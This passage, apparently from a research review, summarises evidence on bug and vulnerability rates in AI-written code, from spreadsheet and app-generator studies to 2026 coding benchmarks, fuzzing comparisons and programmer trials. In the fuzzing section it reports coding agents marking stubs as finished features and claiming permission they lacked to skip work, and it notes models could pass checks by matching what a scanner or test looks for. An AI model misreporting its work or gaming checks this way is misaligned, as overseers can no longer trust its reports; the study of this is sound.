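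Ray, Devanbu and Filkov replied in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* (2019) that the critics had largely replicated their findings. They pointed out that their 2017 journal version had already corrected the TypeScript mistake, and they blamed most of the remaining disagreement on an overly strict statistical correction. Some correction is necessary, because testing 16 languages at the usual 5% level gives a 56% chance of at least one false alarm even if no language differs. With a milder standard correction, seven languages still stand out in the cleaned data. Ray and colleagues agreed that the effects were small and that there might be none. Berger's side replied again in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019).

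Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2021) reanalysed the original data in *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data*, using methods that estimate a range of plausible values instead of giving a yes or no. They concluded that there is no simple answer in these data to which languages are more prone to faults.

Comparisons of AI-written and human code that use GitHub records face the same problems. Coding agents often write their own commit messages, so a keyword search may label more or fewer of their commits as bug fixes even if the code is equally buggy. Projects that adopt AI may also be younger than those that don't, and Berger and colleagues found that bug rates generally fall as a project ages. Labelling alone could produce a 15% difference between AI and human code, but it would be less likely to explain a doubling.

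### Spreadsheets

A spreadsheet formula is a small program, and before AI, spreadsheets probably had more non-professional programmers than any other kind of software. Panko cites an analysis of files made public in the legal proceedings over Enron, the failed energy company. It found 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas, and more than 20 million formula cells in total. Another count found 65,806 spreadsheets on the department servers of two organisations, averaging over 4,000 formulas each.

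In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets for assigned tasks, and on average 3.9% of their cells were wrong. That is close to the 1.9% to 3.7% of lines that reviewers found wrong in professional code, though cells and lines are different units and the spreadsheets weren't built in a workplace.

Even a small error rate per cell makes an error likely in a long enough chain of formulas. If each formula independently has the same probability p of being wrong, a chain of n formulas contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

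| Error rate per cell | Chance of an error in 25 cells | Chance of an error in 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% |

A tool that cut the error rate per cell from 1% to 0.1% would therefore make 100-cell spreadsheets much more reliable, but about one in ten would still contain an error.

Audits of real spreadsheets mostly agree with this arithmetic, although the results depend on how thoroughly the auditors check. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) summarises field audits of 367 spreadsheets that found errors in only 24%, but the most recent of those audits used better methods and found errors in at least 86%. Panko's later review covers 85 spreadsheets that auditors inspected for several days each, finding errors in 94%. Most of the inspectors were commercial auditing firms, and companies probably hire them for their largest or most worrying files,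 so the rate for all spreadsheets may be lower.

The choice of what to count matters as much. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that many audits find significant errors to be very widespread, but that "show stopper" errors occur in only about 5% of spreadsheets. Copying a formula also copies any mistake in it. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which a single error affected about ten cells on average. An auditor who counts every wrong cell will therefore report about ten times as many errors as one who counts only the original mistakes. Panko and Halverson preferred to count each mistake once, in the cell where it started.

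Inexperienced people make more mistakes, but the gap is smaller than one might expect. Panko cites tables from human error research in which workers with less than six months' experience make at most about twice as many errors as skilled ones, and about the same number when the work is routine and the pressure moderate. Spreadsheet experiments found even less difference. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) describes one in which error rates didn't differ significantly between undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience and business students with at least 250 hours of it. In another, experience made people faster at inspecting a spreadsheet but no better at finding its errors.

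If that holds for software, the advantage of professional teams comes less from individual skill than from having several people check the work. Panko reports that a single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in a piece of code, which is why companies inspect in teams of three to five or more. If each inspector misses 70% of errors and they miss different things, three inspectors together miss 34% and five miss 17%. Real teams do worse than this because inspectors overlook many of the same errors. People who inspected spreadsheets alone found more than lone code inspectors, averaging 60% of errors across nine experiments. But in one test of experienced developers, nobody found all 14 errors, and each of the three hardest was found by fewer than a tenth of them.

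People who build spreadsheets also tend to be overconfident. Panko writes that every empirical study has found this along with many errors. He attributes the overconfidence to people remembering the mistakes they catch and never learning about the ones they miss, so that fixing errors makes them feel they have been careful. A newcomer who watches a coding agent clear ten error messages in a row may become overconfident in the same way.

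The kinds of error people make in spreadsheets show where a model could help. In one of Panko's experiments, 45% of the errors were mistakes of logic, such as the wrong formula for the problem, 23% were mechanical slips, such as pointing to the wrong cell, and 31% were omissions. In another, omissions made up 53% and mechanical slips only 3%, partly because the wording of the task made it easy to leave things out. A tool that fixed only mechanical slips would therefore have left most of the errors in both experiments. Current models can also get much of the logic right. Omissions are harder, because the user's request may not show that something is missing, and the people in Virk and Liu's surveys rarely noticed missing steps.

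Spreadsheets are a better guide to ordinary bugs than to vulnerabilities. A budget file is rarely exposed to the open internet, so its errors lead to wrong decisions but seldom to break-ins. The person who made the spreadsheet also wrote its formulas and can click on any cell to see how it works, while someone who vibe codes a budgeting app may never see the calculation.

### App generators and copied code

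Online app generators are closer to today's AI app builders. Customers visit a website and choose components such as login forms, calendars and maps, which the service assembles into a phone app. They often can't write any code themselves. For *The Rise of the Citizen Developer*, Oltrogge, Derr and colleagues collected 2,291,898 free Android apps from Google's store between 2015 and 2017 and looked for traces that each generator leaves in its apps, such as file names and signing keys. They attributed at least 255,216 apps, or 11.1%, to generators. Together these apps had more than 1.14 billion downloads, though most had few users.

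They then audited the 13 most popular generators, building up to three apps with each service, starting with one that only displayed a message, and comparing them with ten randomly chosen store apps from the same service. Eleven of the 13 services put the same program code into every app and changed only a settings file. As a result, even the app that only displayed a message asked for 7 to 21 permissions on these services, including access to the camera and contacts.

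All 13 generators produced apps with at least one known type of security weakness. Apps from six of them did not properly check that they were connected to the right server, which can let an attacker on the same network impersonate it. Apps from seven used cryptography insecurely. Paid services were no safer than free ones. The two generators that included only the code a customer had asked for had the fewest problems.

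One app generator, Seattle Cloud, left a component open that let other apps on the phone read private files, including one that stored user names and passwords. Oltrogge and colleagues searched all 60,314 of its apps and found the open component in every one. This counts as 60,314 bugs if the rate is measured per app, but as one bug if it is measured per line of distinct code, and the service could correct it in one place.

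The study had no matched group of hand-written apps, so it can't show that generated apps were worse. Oltrogge and colleagues say the generators made the same mistakes as ordinary developers. They judge the generators' effect to be negative because one service's mistake reaches thousands of apps. The audit also looked only for security and privacy problems, so it provides little evidence about whether the apps did what their makers wanted.

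Customers of the earlier app builders couldn't edit the code, so the security of their apps depended almost entirely on the engineers who wrote the template. An AI app builder's defaults matter for the same reason, and a flaw that a popular model often produces can spread just as widely. But a model writes new code for each request, so its flaws vary from one app to the next and are harder to find with a single search. Improving the model doesn't fix programs it has already written unless someone goes back and updates them. AI app builders also give users far more freedom than a menu of components does. A newcomer can ask for her own rules about who may see which records, and get them wrong in ways a template wouldn't have allowed.

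Professionals copy code too. Among the GitHub projects in the language dispute, Berger and colleagues found 18 related to bitcoin, a project that people often copied and modified. They deleted 27,450 duplicate commits from the full dataset to avoid counting the same bugs twice. Copying a project also copies its bugs, and a later fix to the original reaches the copy only if somebody applies it there. AI models mostly learn patterns from many programs, so they copy less literally, but Li and colleagues expected them to reproduce bugs from their training code in much the same way.

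Software teams have long built quick prototypes to try out ideas, and customers who saw a polished screen often wanted to use the prototype as the finished product. *Lost in Code Generation* (Cito and Bork, 2025) argues that the engineers who built prototypes generally knew what work they had put off, such as checks on the data. It argues that many vibe coders don't know this, so they take the same risk without noticing. The paper offers no measurements, but the app generators fit its description, because their customers couldn't see what the service had left out.

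## Error rates of code written by models alone

Researchers measure how many bugs a model writes on its own by giving it a task and testing the code without correcting it first. In such tests, models have improved greatly since 2021 at writing code that works, but less at writing code that resists attack.

### How the tests work

To measure how often a model's code fails, researchers give the model written tasks and run functional tests, which check whether its code works. They hide these tests so that the model can't write code just to pass them. The score is usually the share of tasks for which the code passes every test.

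In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of the short Python problems it was tested on, and each extra step in an instruction cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real Python projects, was 97% in September 2026. Some of that gain may come from memorization. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February because it was "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models had probably seen the tasks or their solutions in training.

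Functional tests mostly cover what ordinary users do, so they can miss vulnerabilities that an attacker would find. Suppose a customer of an online shop opens the page for her order, number 1041. If she can change the number in the web address to 1042 and see a stranger's name and address, the shop has a vulnerability, but a test that opens only her own order will still pass.

Scanning code for such flaws takes little effort, but the scanners that Tang and colleagues tested were barely better than chance at telling vulnerable files from fixed ones. Attacking the running program is more reliable. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. They removed the code around each vulnerability at three scales (a function, a file, or a large part of the project) and described what the missing code should do without mentioning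 security. An agent then wrote the code, and hidden tests checked whether it worked and replayed an attack on it.

The team's security experts rewrote the tests that came with the public cases because many only searched the source text, and an agent could have passed some of them by adding the right comment. The main score is the share of tasks on which the code both works and resists the attack, because a program that does nothing would resist every attack.

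Bad tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) used a corrected version of the CyberSecEval benchmark. In the original, a model could complete some tasks only by writing insecure code. Removing those tasks raised the share of secure answers by 10.4 percentage points.

### Where the errors come from

A model learns to write code by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of public programs, so it also learns their mistakes. Wu and colleagues had experts read 120 failed attempts, 20 from each of six models. The experts found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol often rebuilt the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reproduced original code word for word more often than any of the other models.

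Models also fail when a request leaves out information they need. They produced working, secure code in 34% of attempts where the risk was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, but in only 0.7% where the risk was revealing data that a user should not see. Good programmers check the length of a list without a reminder, but which data a page may reveal depends on the owner's rules, which the request didn't include.

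In one task, the Chinese model Kimi-K3 had to write a feature that imports settings from uploaded files. It used a common Java library in its default mode, which lets an uploaded file create objects inside the program, a weakness an attacker can exploit. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug they exposed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe mode and passed all the tests.

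Models also imitate faults in the code around them. In 2021, Codex's developers wrote solutions to 30 problems, each with a subtle bug such as an off-by-one error, and placed three of them before each new problem. Codex then wrote worse code than it did after three correct solutions, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The developers attributed the worse code to Codex continuing its prompt in the most likely way, since buggy code is likely to be followed by more buggy code. They doubted that the unusual examples had merely confused the model, because similar bugs are common in public code.

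Even code that never runs can have this effect. Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, which the computer skips. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comment Traps*, found commented-out code in 13% of the Python files in 6,403 popular GitHub projects. They took 1,000 files in which a static-analysis tool had found a fault, cut out the faulty lines, and had the AI coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor fill the gap using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

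Without commented-out code nearby, the tools put the same fault back in 394 to 589 of the 1,000 files, depending on the tool and model. When the researchers left the faulty lines nearby as a comment, the count rose by 21% to 25% on average, for example from 394 to 483 for Copilot with GPT-4o. With the comment in the worst position, it rose by 58%. Commented-out code without faults had less effect. Telling the tools to ignore the comment removed at most 22% of the faults. About a third of the original faults only made the code harder to maintain, and the models date from 2024, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often current models write serious bugs. The results do show that old mistakes in a project can raise the error rate of new code.

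Agents can also repeat mistakes they have already fixed. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents: Claude Code, Qwen Code and OpenAI's Codex agent. Each first wrote code that worked but was vulnerable. When shown the failing security tests, the agents fixed the code 85.7% of the time. In a new session, they worked on another task with the same type of weakness and wrote that type of vulnerability in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

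The agents could write the safe version, but they did not retain the lesson. When the fix stayed in the same conversation, the vulnerability appeared in 13.9% of runs on a close variant of the first task, compared with 36.7% without any earlier fix. The fix made no clear difference on other problems with the same weakness. None of the agents saved the lesson in the notes they load at the start of each session. All three ran on Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model, so stronger models may do better. Newcomers may not know to add the lesson to an agent's instructions, as a professional could.

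### Security scores from 2021 to 2026

The best-known early figure comes from Hammond Pearce and colleagues, who tested GitHub Copilot on 89 programming scenarios in 2021. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable, according to Datta and colleagues. Pearce's team chose scenarios in which a serious weakness was likely, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary code. Huang and colleagues cite a later repeat of the test, in which the share of vulnerable Python suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3% with newer versions of Copilot.

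Datta and colleagues found a similar level in five open models, which they gave 1,404 tasks in eight programming languages. A scanner flagged roughly 25% to 33% of first attempts as insecure, a count that includes answers that weren't complete code. In 2025 Veracode, a company that sells security scanning, reported that about 45% of samples from more than 100 models introduced a common web weakness, with Java the worst language (cited in Andročec, 2026, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*). Its figure deserves less weight than the academic ones because Veracode profits when companies worry about AI code and it tested only 80 tasks.

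Wu and colleagues used harder attack tests, and the scores were lower. Six agents running models from mid-2026 wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The share of tasks with code that was both working and secure ranged from 16.4% for Kimi-K3 to 25.1% for Claude Fable 5. For 56% of the tasks, no model produced secure working code. Wu and colleagues then reran four of the models with a sentence added to each request, asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

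| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

About 28% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs were secure without a security reminder in the request, compared with about 53% with one. Three of the four models could often write a safer version but did not do so unprompted. An AI app builder could add a one-sentence reminder to every request without its users having to know anything about security. But the reminder barely helped with data exposure, where the model would have to work out which information to withhold.

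These percentages come only from tasks that contain a known trap, and the researchers favoured difficult cases, so they don't measure the share of all AI code that is vulnerable. The researchers also didn't give the tasks to human programmers. The software's original developers had fallen into each trap, so a person working from the same description might have done no better. Andročec cites an earlier study that also replayed situations where people had introduced vulnerabilities, and Copilot repeated the vulnerability in about a third of them. Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote Wu and colleagues' benchmark and used Qwen3.8-Max to help build the tests, though that model scored in the middle of the group.

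The type of task matters more than the choice among the leading models. Guo and colleagues ran the same agent and model on two benchmarks. On short Python exercises, 81% of the agent's working code was secure. On SusVibes, whose tasks are feature requests from real Python projects, the figure was 10.5% to 13.5%, whatever security guidance the agent was given. Short exercises probably make AI code look safer than it is in large projects, where the agent has to find out how the rest of the program handles logins, permissions and untrusted input.

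SusVibes also allows a rough comparison over time. In a 2025 result that Andročec cites, a leading agent wrote working code for 61% of the tasks and secure working code for 10.5%, so about half of the tasks ended in code that worked but was vulnerable. In October 2026, Kadam tested thirteen models and found that the leading agents wrote working but vulnerable code on about four tasks in ten. Security rose with general capability across the thirteen models. The number of vulnerable programs may still fall slowly as models improve, because a model that completes more tasks has more chances to write a vulnerability, and the tests count code as insecure only if it works.

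### Whole applications from one prompt

Newcomers usually ask for a complete application, and Andročec's experiment comes closer to that. He had Claude Opus 4.8 build each of six small web applications twice, including a blog, a file-upload service and a shop. The two prompts for each application were identical except that one ended with a general list of security requirements, such as storing passwords only in scrambled form and checking that users are allowed to see the data they request. He examined the unedited code with scanners and automated probes of the running applications, and by hand.

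Andročec confirmed 51 security problems in the applications built from the plain prompts and 24 in those built from the other prompts. All 13 problems that he rated high or critical were in the plain versions. In the plain version of a task manager, the key that signs users' login tokens was written into the source code, so anyone who learned it could log in as any user. No scanner reported this attack, and Andročec had to find it by hand. Many of the remaining problems were minor issues with settings that the prompts did not affect.

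The list of requirements was more detailed than Wu and colleagues' one-line reminder, which may be why it removed every serious problem. Guo and colleagues also found that detail helps. Without guidance, their agents wrote the vulnerability in 27.5% of runs. A one-line reminder lowered this to 25.3%, a published list of 218 security principles to 24.2%, and the relevant principle, rewritten for the kind of code at hand, to 16.7%. To give that last kind of guidance, someone has to know which principle applies, and newcomers generally don't.

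Andročec generated each application only once per prompt and judged all the findings himself, so part of the difference could be luck. In *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, da Mota (2026) ran the same prompt, for an app that records wildlife sightings in a nature park, three times in the free version of each of three AI app builders, Lovable, v0 and Replit. Lovable's results varied widely, with SonarQube, the static-analysis product, raising 59 warnings on one of its apps and 164 and 167 on the other two.

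| Total for three apps | Lovable | v0 | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17,081 | 27,583 | 48,411 |
| Warnings | 390 | 254 | 463 |
| Warnings per 1,000 lines | 22.8 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Warnings classed as bugs | 1 | 5 | 8 |

Lovable had the most warnings per line but the fewest classed as bugs. Replit had about as many warnings per line as v0, but it generated 75% more code for the same requirements, so each of its apps had more warnings. About 60% of Replit's lines were duplicates.

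Nearly all the warnings concerned code that is hard to maintain. Just over half of Lovable's warnings were about functions that newer versions of the underlying tools are phasing out, which da Mota attributes to models learning from older code. He also cites a study in which developers fixed only 13% of SonarQube's warnings on average, so most warnings may not matter much to the people who maintain the code. Nobody tested whether the nine apps met the prompt's requirements, so the results are useful for comparing coding habits but not for estimating how often an app would fail its users. Audits of live applications are better for that.

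### Fuzzing AI-written and human-written programs

Few of these tests compare AI code with human code for the same job. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) did so for ten standard Linux programs, including the search tool grep, the text viewer less, and make, which builds software from source code. The study used fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input until it crashes or hangs (keeps running without responding).

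Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each program in C from its published manual. They could not read or run the existing version. They first turned the manual into a list of features with tests for each, then designed the program and wrote it one feature at a time. Other agents compared the result with the manual and looked for security flaws, and the coding agent fixed what they found. They repeated this until the security audits found nothing serious or reached 20 rounds. A person settled questions that the manual left open and tested the larger programs.

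The researchers then fuzzed both versions of each program with 4,280 random test cases, about 12 gigabytes in total. For every program except `less`, they also used AFL++, a tool that observes which parts of a program run and changes the inputs to reach new parts. They traced each failure to its cause and counted each bug once, however many inputs triggered it.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
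| Lines of code | 71,578 | 65,970 |
| Crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Hangs | 4 | 3 |
| All failures | 19 | 5 |
| Failures per 1,000 lines | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Failures outside shared libraries | 13 | 2 |

Three of the five failures in the AI-written programs came from existing libraries that the human versions also used. The fourth was in a calculator that accepts calculations too large to finish, as does the human version. The fifth was in an indexing program that uses a needlessly slow method and took about 10 minutes on one test file, compared with 15 seconds for the human version. The human-written programs mostly failed through memory errors and commands that call themselves endlessly. For example, the human version of make crashes if a macro (a named piece of text that it expands) refers to itself indirectly, while the AI version limits how deep the expansion can go.

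This is good evidence that AI-written code can crash less often than established human code. But a program can also avoid crashes by doing less. The AI version of the file-transfer program tnftp avoided one crash because it silently discards accented letters and other characters outside basic English text. The AI version of the command shell dash avoided another by rejecting an unusual command that the human version tries to process. Fuzzing doesn't count missing features or wrong answers as failures.

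Missing features were the agents' main problem during development. Their version of less accepted eleven options that did nothing, and these remained after four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Agents reported features as complete when they had written only a stub, and sometimes claimed permission they had not been given to skip features. The AI version of make passed all its own tests and more than 20 audits, but could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers discovered this by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and the repairs took about another week.

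The audits may also explain much of the AI versions' advantage. Shafique and colleagues did not run the same security audits on the human-written programs and fix what they found, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who wrote the code from the effect of how thoroughly it was checked. The human versions had a different advantage, because users have been reporting bugs in them for years, while the AI versions were new.

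### What happens when someone responds

Apart from the fuzzing study, these tests mostly score a model's first answer. Wu and colleagues gave each agent one attempt and no way to ask questions. In practice, a user who sees an error can ask for a correction, and a reviewer may reject the code, so fewer bugs would remain than in these tests.

More rounds of AI-assisted refinement do not always make code more secure. Andročec cites an experiment in which five rounds raised the number of critical vulnerabilities by 37.6%. Datta and colleagues found that the average share of secure answers rose from 70.7% to 79.4% after three rounds, with most of the gain in the first. The results may differ because they showed each model what a scanner had found in its last attempt. They then graded the new answer with the same scanner, so a model could raise its score by avoiding the patterns that the scanner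 recognises.

Kadam compared having a model repeatedly correct its code with a simpler method, generating several answers and keeping the best, using the same amount of computing for each. Feeding a scanner's warnings back to the model beat the simpler method only on the scanner's own count of problems. On all four models he tested this way, an AI judge rated the corrected code lower.

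## Controlled experiments with programmers

The number of bugs in a program depends on the programmer as well as the model's error rate, because a person decides which code to keep. She may catch the model's mistakes or accept mistakes she wouldn't have made herself. Researchers have tested this by giving an AI tool to some people and not to others. Almost everyone in these trials could already program, so the trials are better evidence about junior and senior programmers than about newcomers.

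### Two experiments on security

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked 47 people, about 85% of them students, to write five short pieces of security-related code. They randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant that ran Codex and 14 to work without one. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web. In the table, an answer can count as secure even if it didn't work.

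| Task | Works, with AI | Works, without | Secure, with AI | Secure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 67% | 79% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 55% | 64% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only (Python) | 45% | 36% | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 52% | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas (C) | 15% | 21% | 21% | 14% |

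In the folder task, the program had to open files in a folder called "safedir" and refuse all others. One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added that it should not open anything outside the folder. The assistant returned code that checked whether the file's address began with the folder's name, and the participant submitted it. This check is insecure because an address can begin with the folder's name and still lead outside the folder if it includes two dots, which mean "one folder up". Participants who solved the task securely already knew to work out the file's real location before checking it, or learned this from the web.

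Perry and colleagues also asked people how secure they thought their answers were, and on every task the AI group's average rating was higher than the control group's. On the folder task, average trust in the assistant was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure ones. In the AI group, 87% of secure answers needed significant edits to the assistant's code. People who know little about security may both trust the assistant more and write worse code, so the ratings don't show that trust caused the bugs.

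The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The control group had 14 people, so each one counts for 7 percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the five tasks and adjusted for security training, student status and years of programming, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. The p-value was 0.056, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The paper also gives two figures for the share of the control group whose database code was open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The share is 7% in the text and 21% in the results table. The AI group's share was 36%, and if 21% is right, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

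In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller difference. They randomly divided 105 students into two groups, and 29 from each group handed in code. Both groups had two weeks to complete 11 functions (small named pieces of code) in a shopping-list program written in C, a language in which the programmer manages the computer's memory by hand. One group had an autocomplete assistant that ran a less powerful Codex model than the one in Perry and colleagues' experiment.

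Three of the researchers read all the code without knowing which group had written it and marked the bugs that could affect security. They called a bug severe if its type was on a public list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. They then tested whether the AI group's rate of severe bugs per line was more than 10% higher than the control group's, a margin they took from medical trials. Among functions that compiled, they could rule this out (p = 0.04). Among functions that also passed the basic tests, the AI group had 22% fewer severe bugs per line, but the same test fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

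The other ways of counting are less favourable to the assistant.

| Functions that passed the basic tests | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 84 | 124 | +48% |
| Severe security bugs in them | 180 | 278 | +54% |
| Severe security bugs per function | 2.14 | 2.24 | +5% |

The AI group therefore had fewer severe bugs per line, slightly more per function and over 50% more in total. Both groups were assigned the same 11 functions, and the AI group had more bugs partly because it finished more of them. In a real project, the students without AI would have had to finish the rest eventually, and they would have added more bugs.

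Students in the AI group wrote about 60% of their lines themselves and took about 34% from the assistant, with or without edits. Their own lines contained 63% of the bugs and the assistant's contained 36%, so the two sources had about the same number of bugs per line. Some bugs spread through suggestions, including a common type in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it. Of the 24 AI-group students whose code had this bug, 17 were shown it in a suggestion before it appeared in their own file. One student saw 69 suggestions that contained it, accepted five and handed in a program with four copies of it.

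Both experiments relied mostly on students, and Perry and colleagues used the stronger model, so the participants and the quality of the model probably don't explain the different results. The tasks probably matter most. In four of Perry and colleagues' five tasks, a secure answer required knowledge that the request didn't supply, such as which library is safe to use. Dangerous mistakes in C are often routine slips in handling memory, and students made so many without the assistant that it had less room to make things worse. Functions from the control group that passed the tests still had more than two severe bugs each. Perry and colleagues' only C task also showed no clear harm, although the assistant often replied in the wrong language and nobody copied its answers directly.

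The tools and working conditions differed too. The C students with AI accepted or rejected a few suggested lines at a time, while Perry and colleagues' participants could ask for a complete answer and paste it in. Perry's participants spent 11 to 14 minutes on most tasks, whereas the C students had two weeks and a set of tests to run. Newcomers work more like Perry's participants, because they ask for whole pieces of code.

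### Can other people maintain the code?

Bugs can also enter a program later, when somebody changes code that is hard to follow. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code that people write with AI is harder for others to extend. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. First, 76 of them added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, 39 with assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT. The researchers then randomly gave each of the other 75 either an AI-assisted or a hand-written solution to extend without AI.

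The second group of developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend hand-written code, but the times varied so much that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56). Automated tests covered about 70% of the lines in both cases. The average CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has features known to make it hard to read, was 8.49 for solutions that started from AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the others. CodeScene, which employs Borg, sells the tool that calculates this score.

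The averages were similar, but the two groups created somewhat different kinds of mess. Developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complicated function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for hand-written code. They also more often added long compound conditions (18% against 3%), which are a common place for logic errors. Developers who extended hand-written code more often passed around long lists of loose values (26% against 8%), which are easy to mix up.

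The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on maintainability, but it could have missed a moderate one. Borg and colleagues planned for at least 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also left out every solution that failed the acceptance tests, which check whether a program does what the client asked. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of maintenance, but it removes the code with the most obvious bugs.

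The first phase also gives some evidence on whether AI makes programs longer. People with AI added a median of 123 lines and people without it added 166, but the means were 643 with AI and 216 without. Four people account for much of the difference in means, including one who added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large library. The participants had largely chosen their own way of working, so these figures can't establish what AI caused. They suggest, though, that a few heavy users can produce most of the extra code, which an average per developer would hide.

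### Speed, and what happened to quality

The total number of bugs depends on how much code people ship, so trials that measure speed are relevant even if they don't measure bugs. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave GitHub Copilot to some of them, chosen at random. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%, with a plausible range of 21% to 89%. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

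Peng and colleagues stopped the clock when a program passed 12 tests that participants could see, so every finished program was equally correct by this measure. They didn't examine quality beyond that. They paid participants between $20 and $160 depending on speed, which gave them no reason to keep checking once the tests passed. People with Copilot were 7 percentage points more likely to complete the task, but the plausible range ran from 11 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

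Cui and colleagues (2025) ran much larger trials, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. According to Borg and colleagues' summary, developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks per week over two to eight months. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes this as roughly half of Peng and colleagues' figure, but that figure measures time saved per task, not extra tasks completed. Someone who needs 55.8% less time per task could do 126% more tasks in the same hours, so the gap is about fivefold. Part of it arises because developers spend much of the working week on things other than writing code.

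Cui and colleagues' only measure of quality was the share of successful builds. A build turns source code into a program that can run, and usually runs automatic tests too, so a failed build often catches a bug early. At Accenture, the success rate was significantly lower with Copilot, but there was no difference across the three companies combined. This measure misses bugs that make it into released software, which matter most here.

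According to Borg and colleagues, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) had about 100 people at ANZ Bank solve algorithmic problems in Python over six weeks. People with Copilot finished 42.3% faster and wrote code with fewer bugs. This is some of the best experimental evidence for the optimists, although short algorithmic problems suit the tools well and the researchers didn't disclose all their methods. In Imai's experiment, which Sandoval and colleagues summarise, 21 developers wrote a Minesweeper game with either Copilot or a human partner. Those with Copilot wrote more lines in the same time, but their code was of lower quality. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether Copilot lowers quality compared with programming without help.

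Other trials found smaller gains in speed, or none. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) covers 96 Google engineers who worked on a realistic C++ task. Those with AI features were about 21% faster, but Borg and colleagues report that the difference was not significant after adjusting for the engineers' proficiency and their familiarity with the task.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and took 246 real tasks from those projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards,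 the developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

The 19% figure is weak evidence about today's coding agents, which are much more capable than the early-2025 tools. The developers also knew their code unusually well, so they had less to gain from help than most people. The finding that they wrongly believed they had saved time may hold up better. Developers who make this mistake will overestimate how much time they have left for checking. Peng and colleagues' participants, however, underestimated their gain, putting it at 35%, well below the measured one. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of studies of AI assistants and productivity, found that results based on opinions were mostly positive, while objective measurements included many more neutral and negative results.

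### Learning to find bugs

Relying on an AI assistant may also stop people from getting better at finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year but had never used Trio, a library for programs that handle several jobs at once. The engineers completed two coding tasks with Trio, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz.

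Anthropic reports that the AI group showed less understanding on the quiz, averaging 50% compared with 67% for the other group. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

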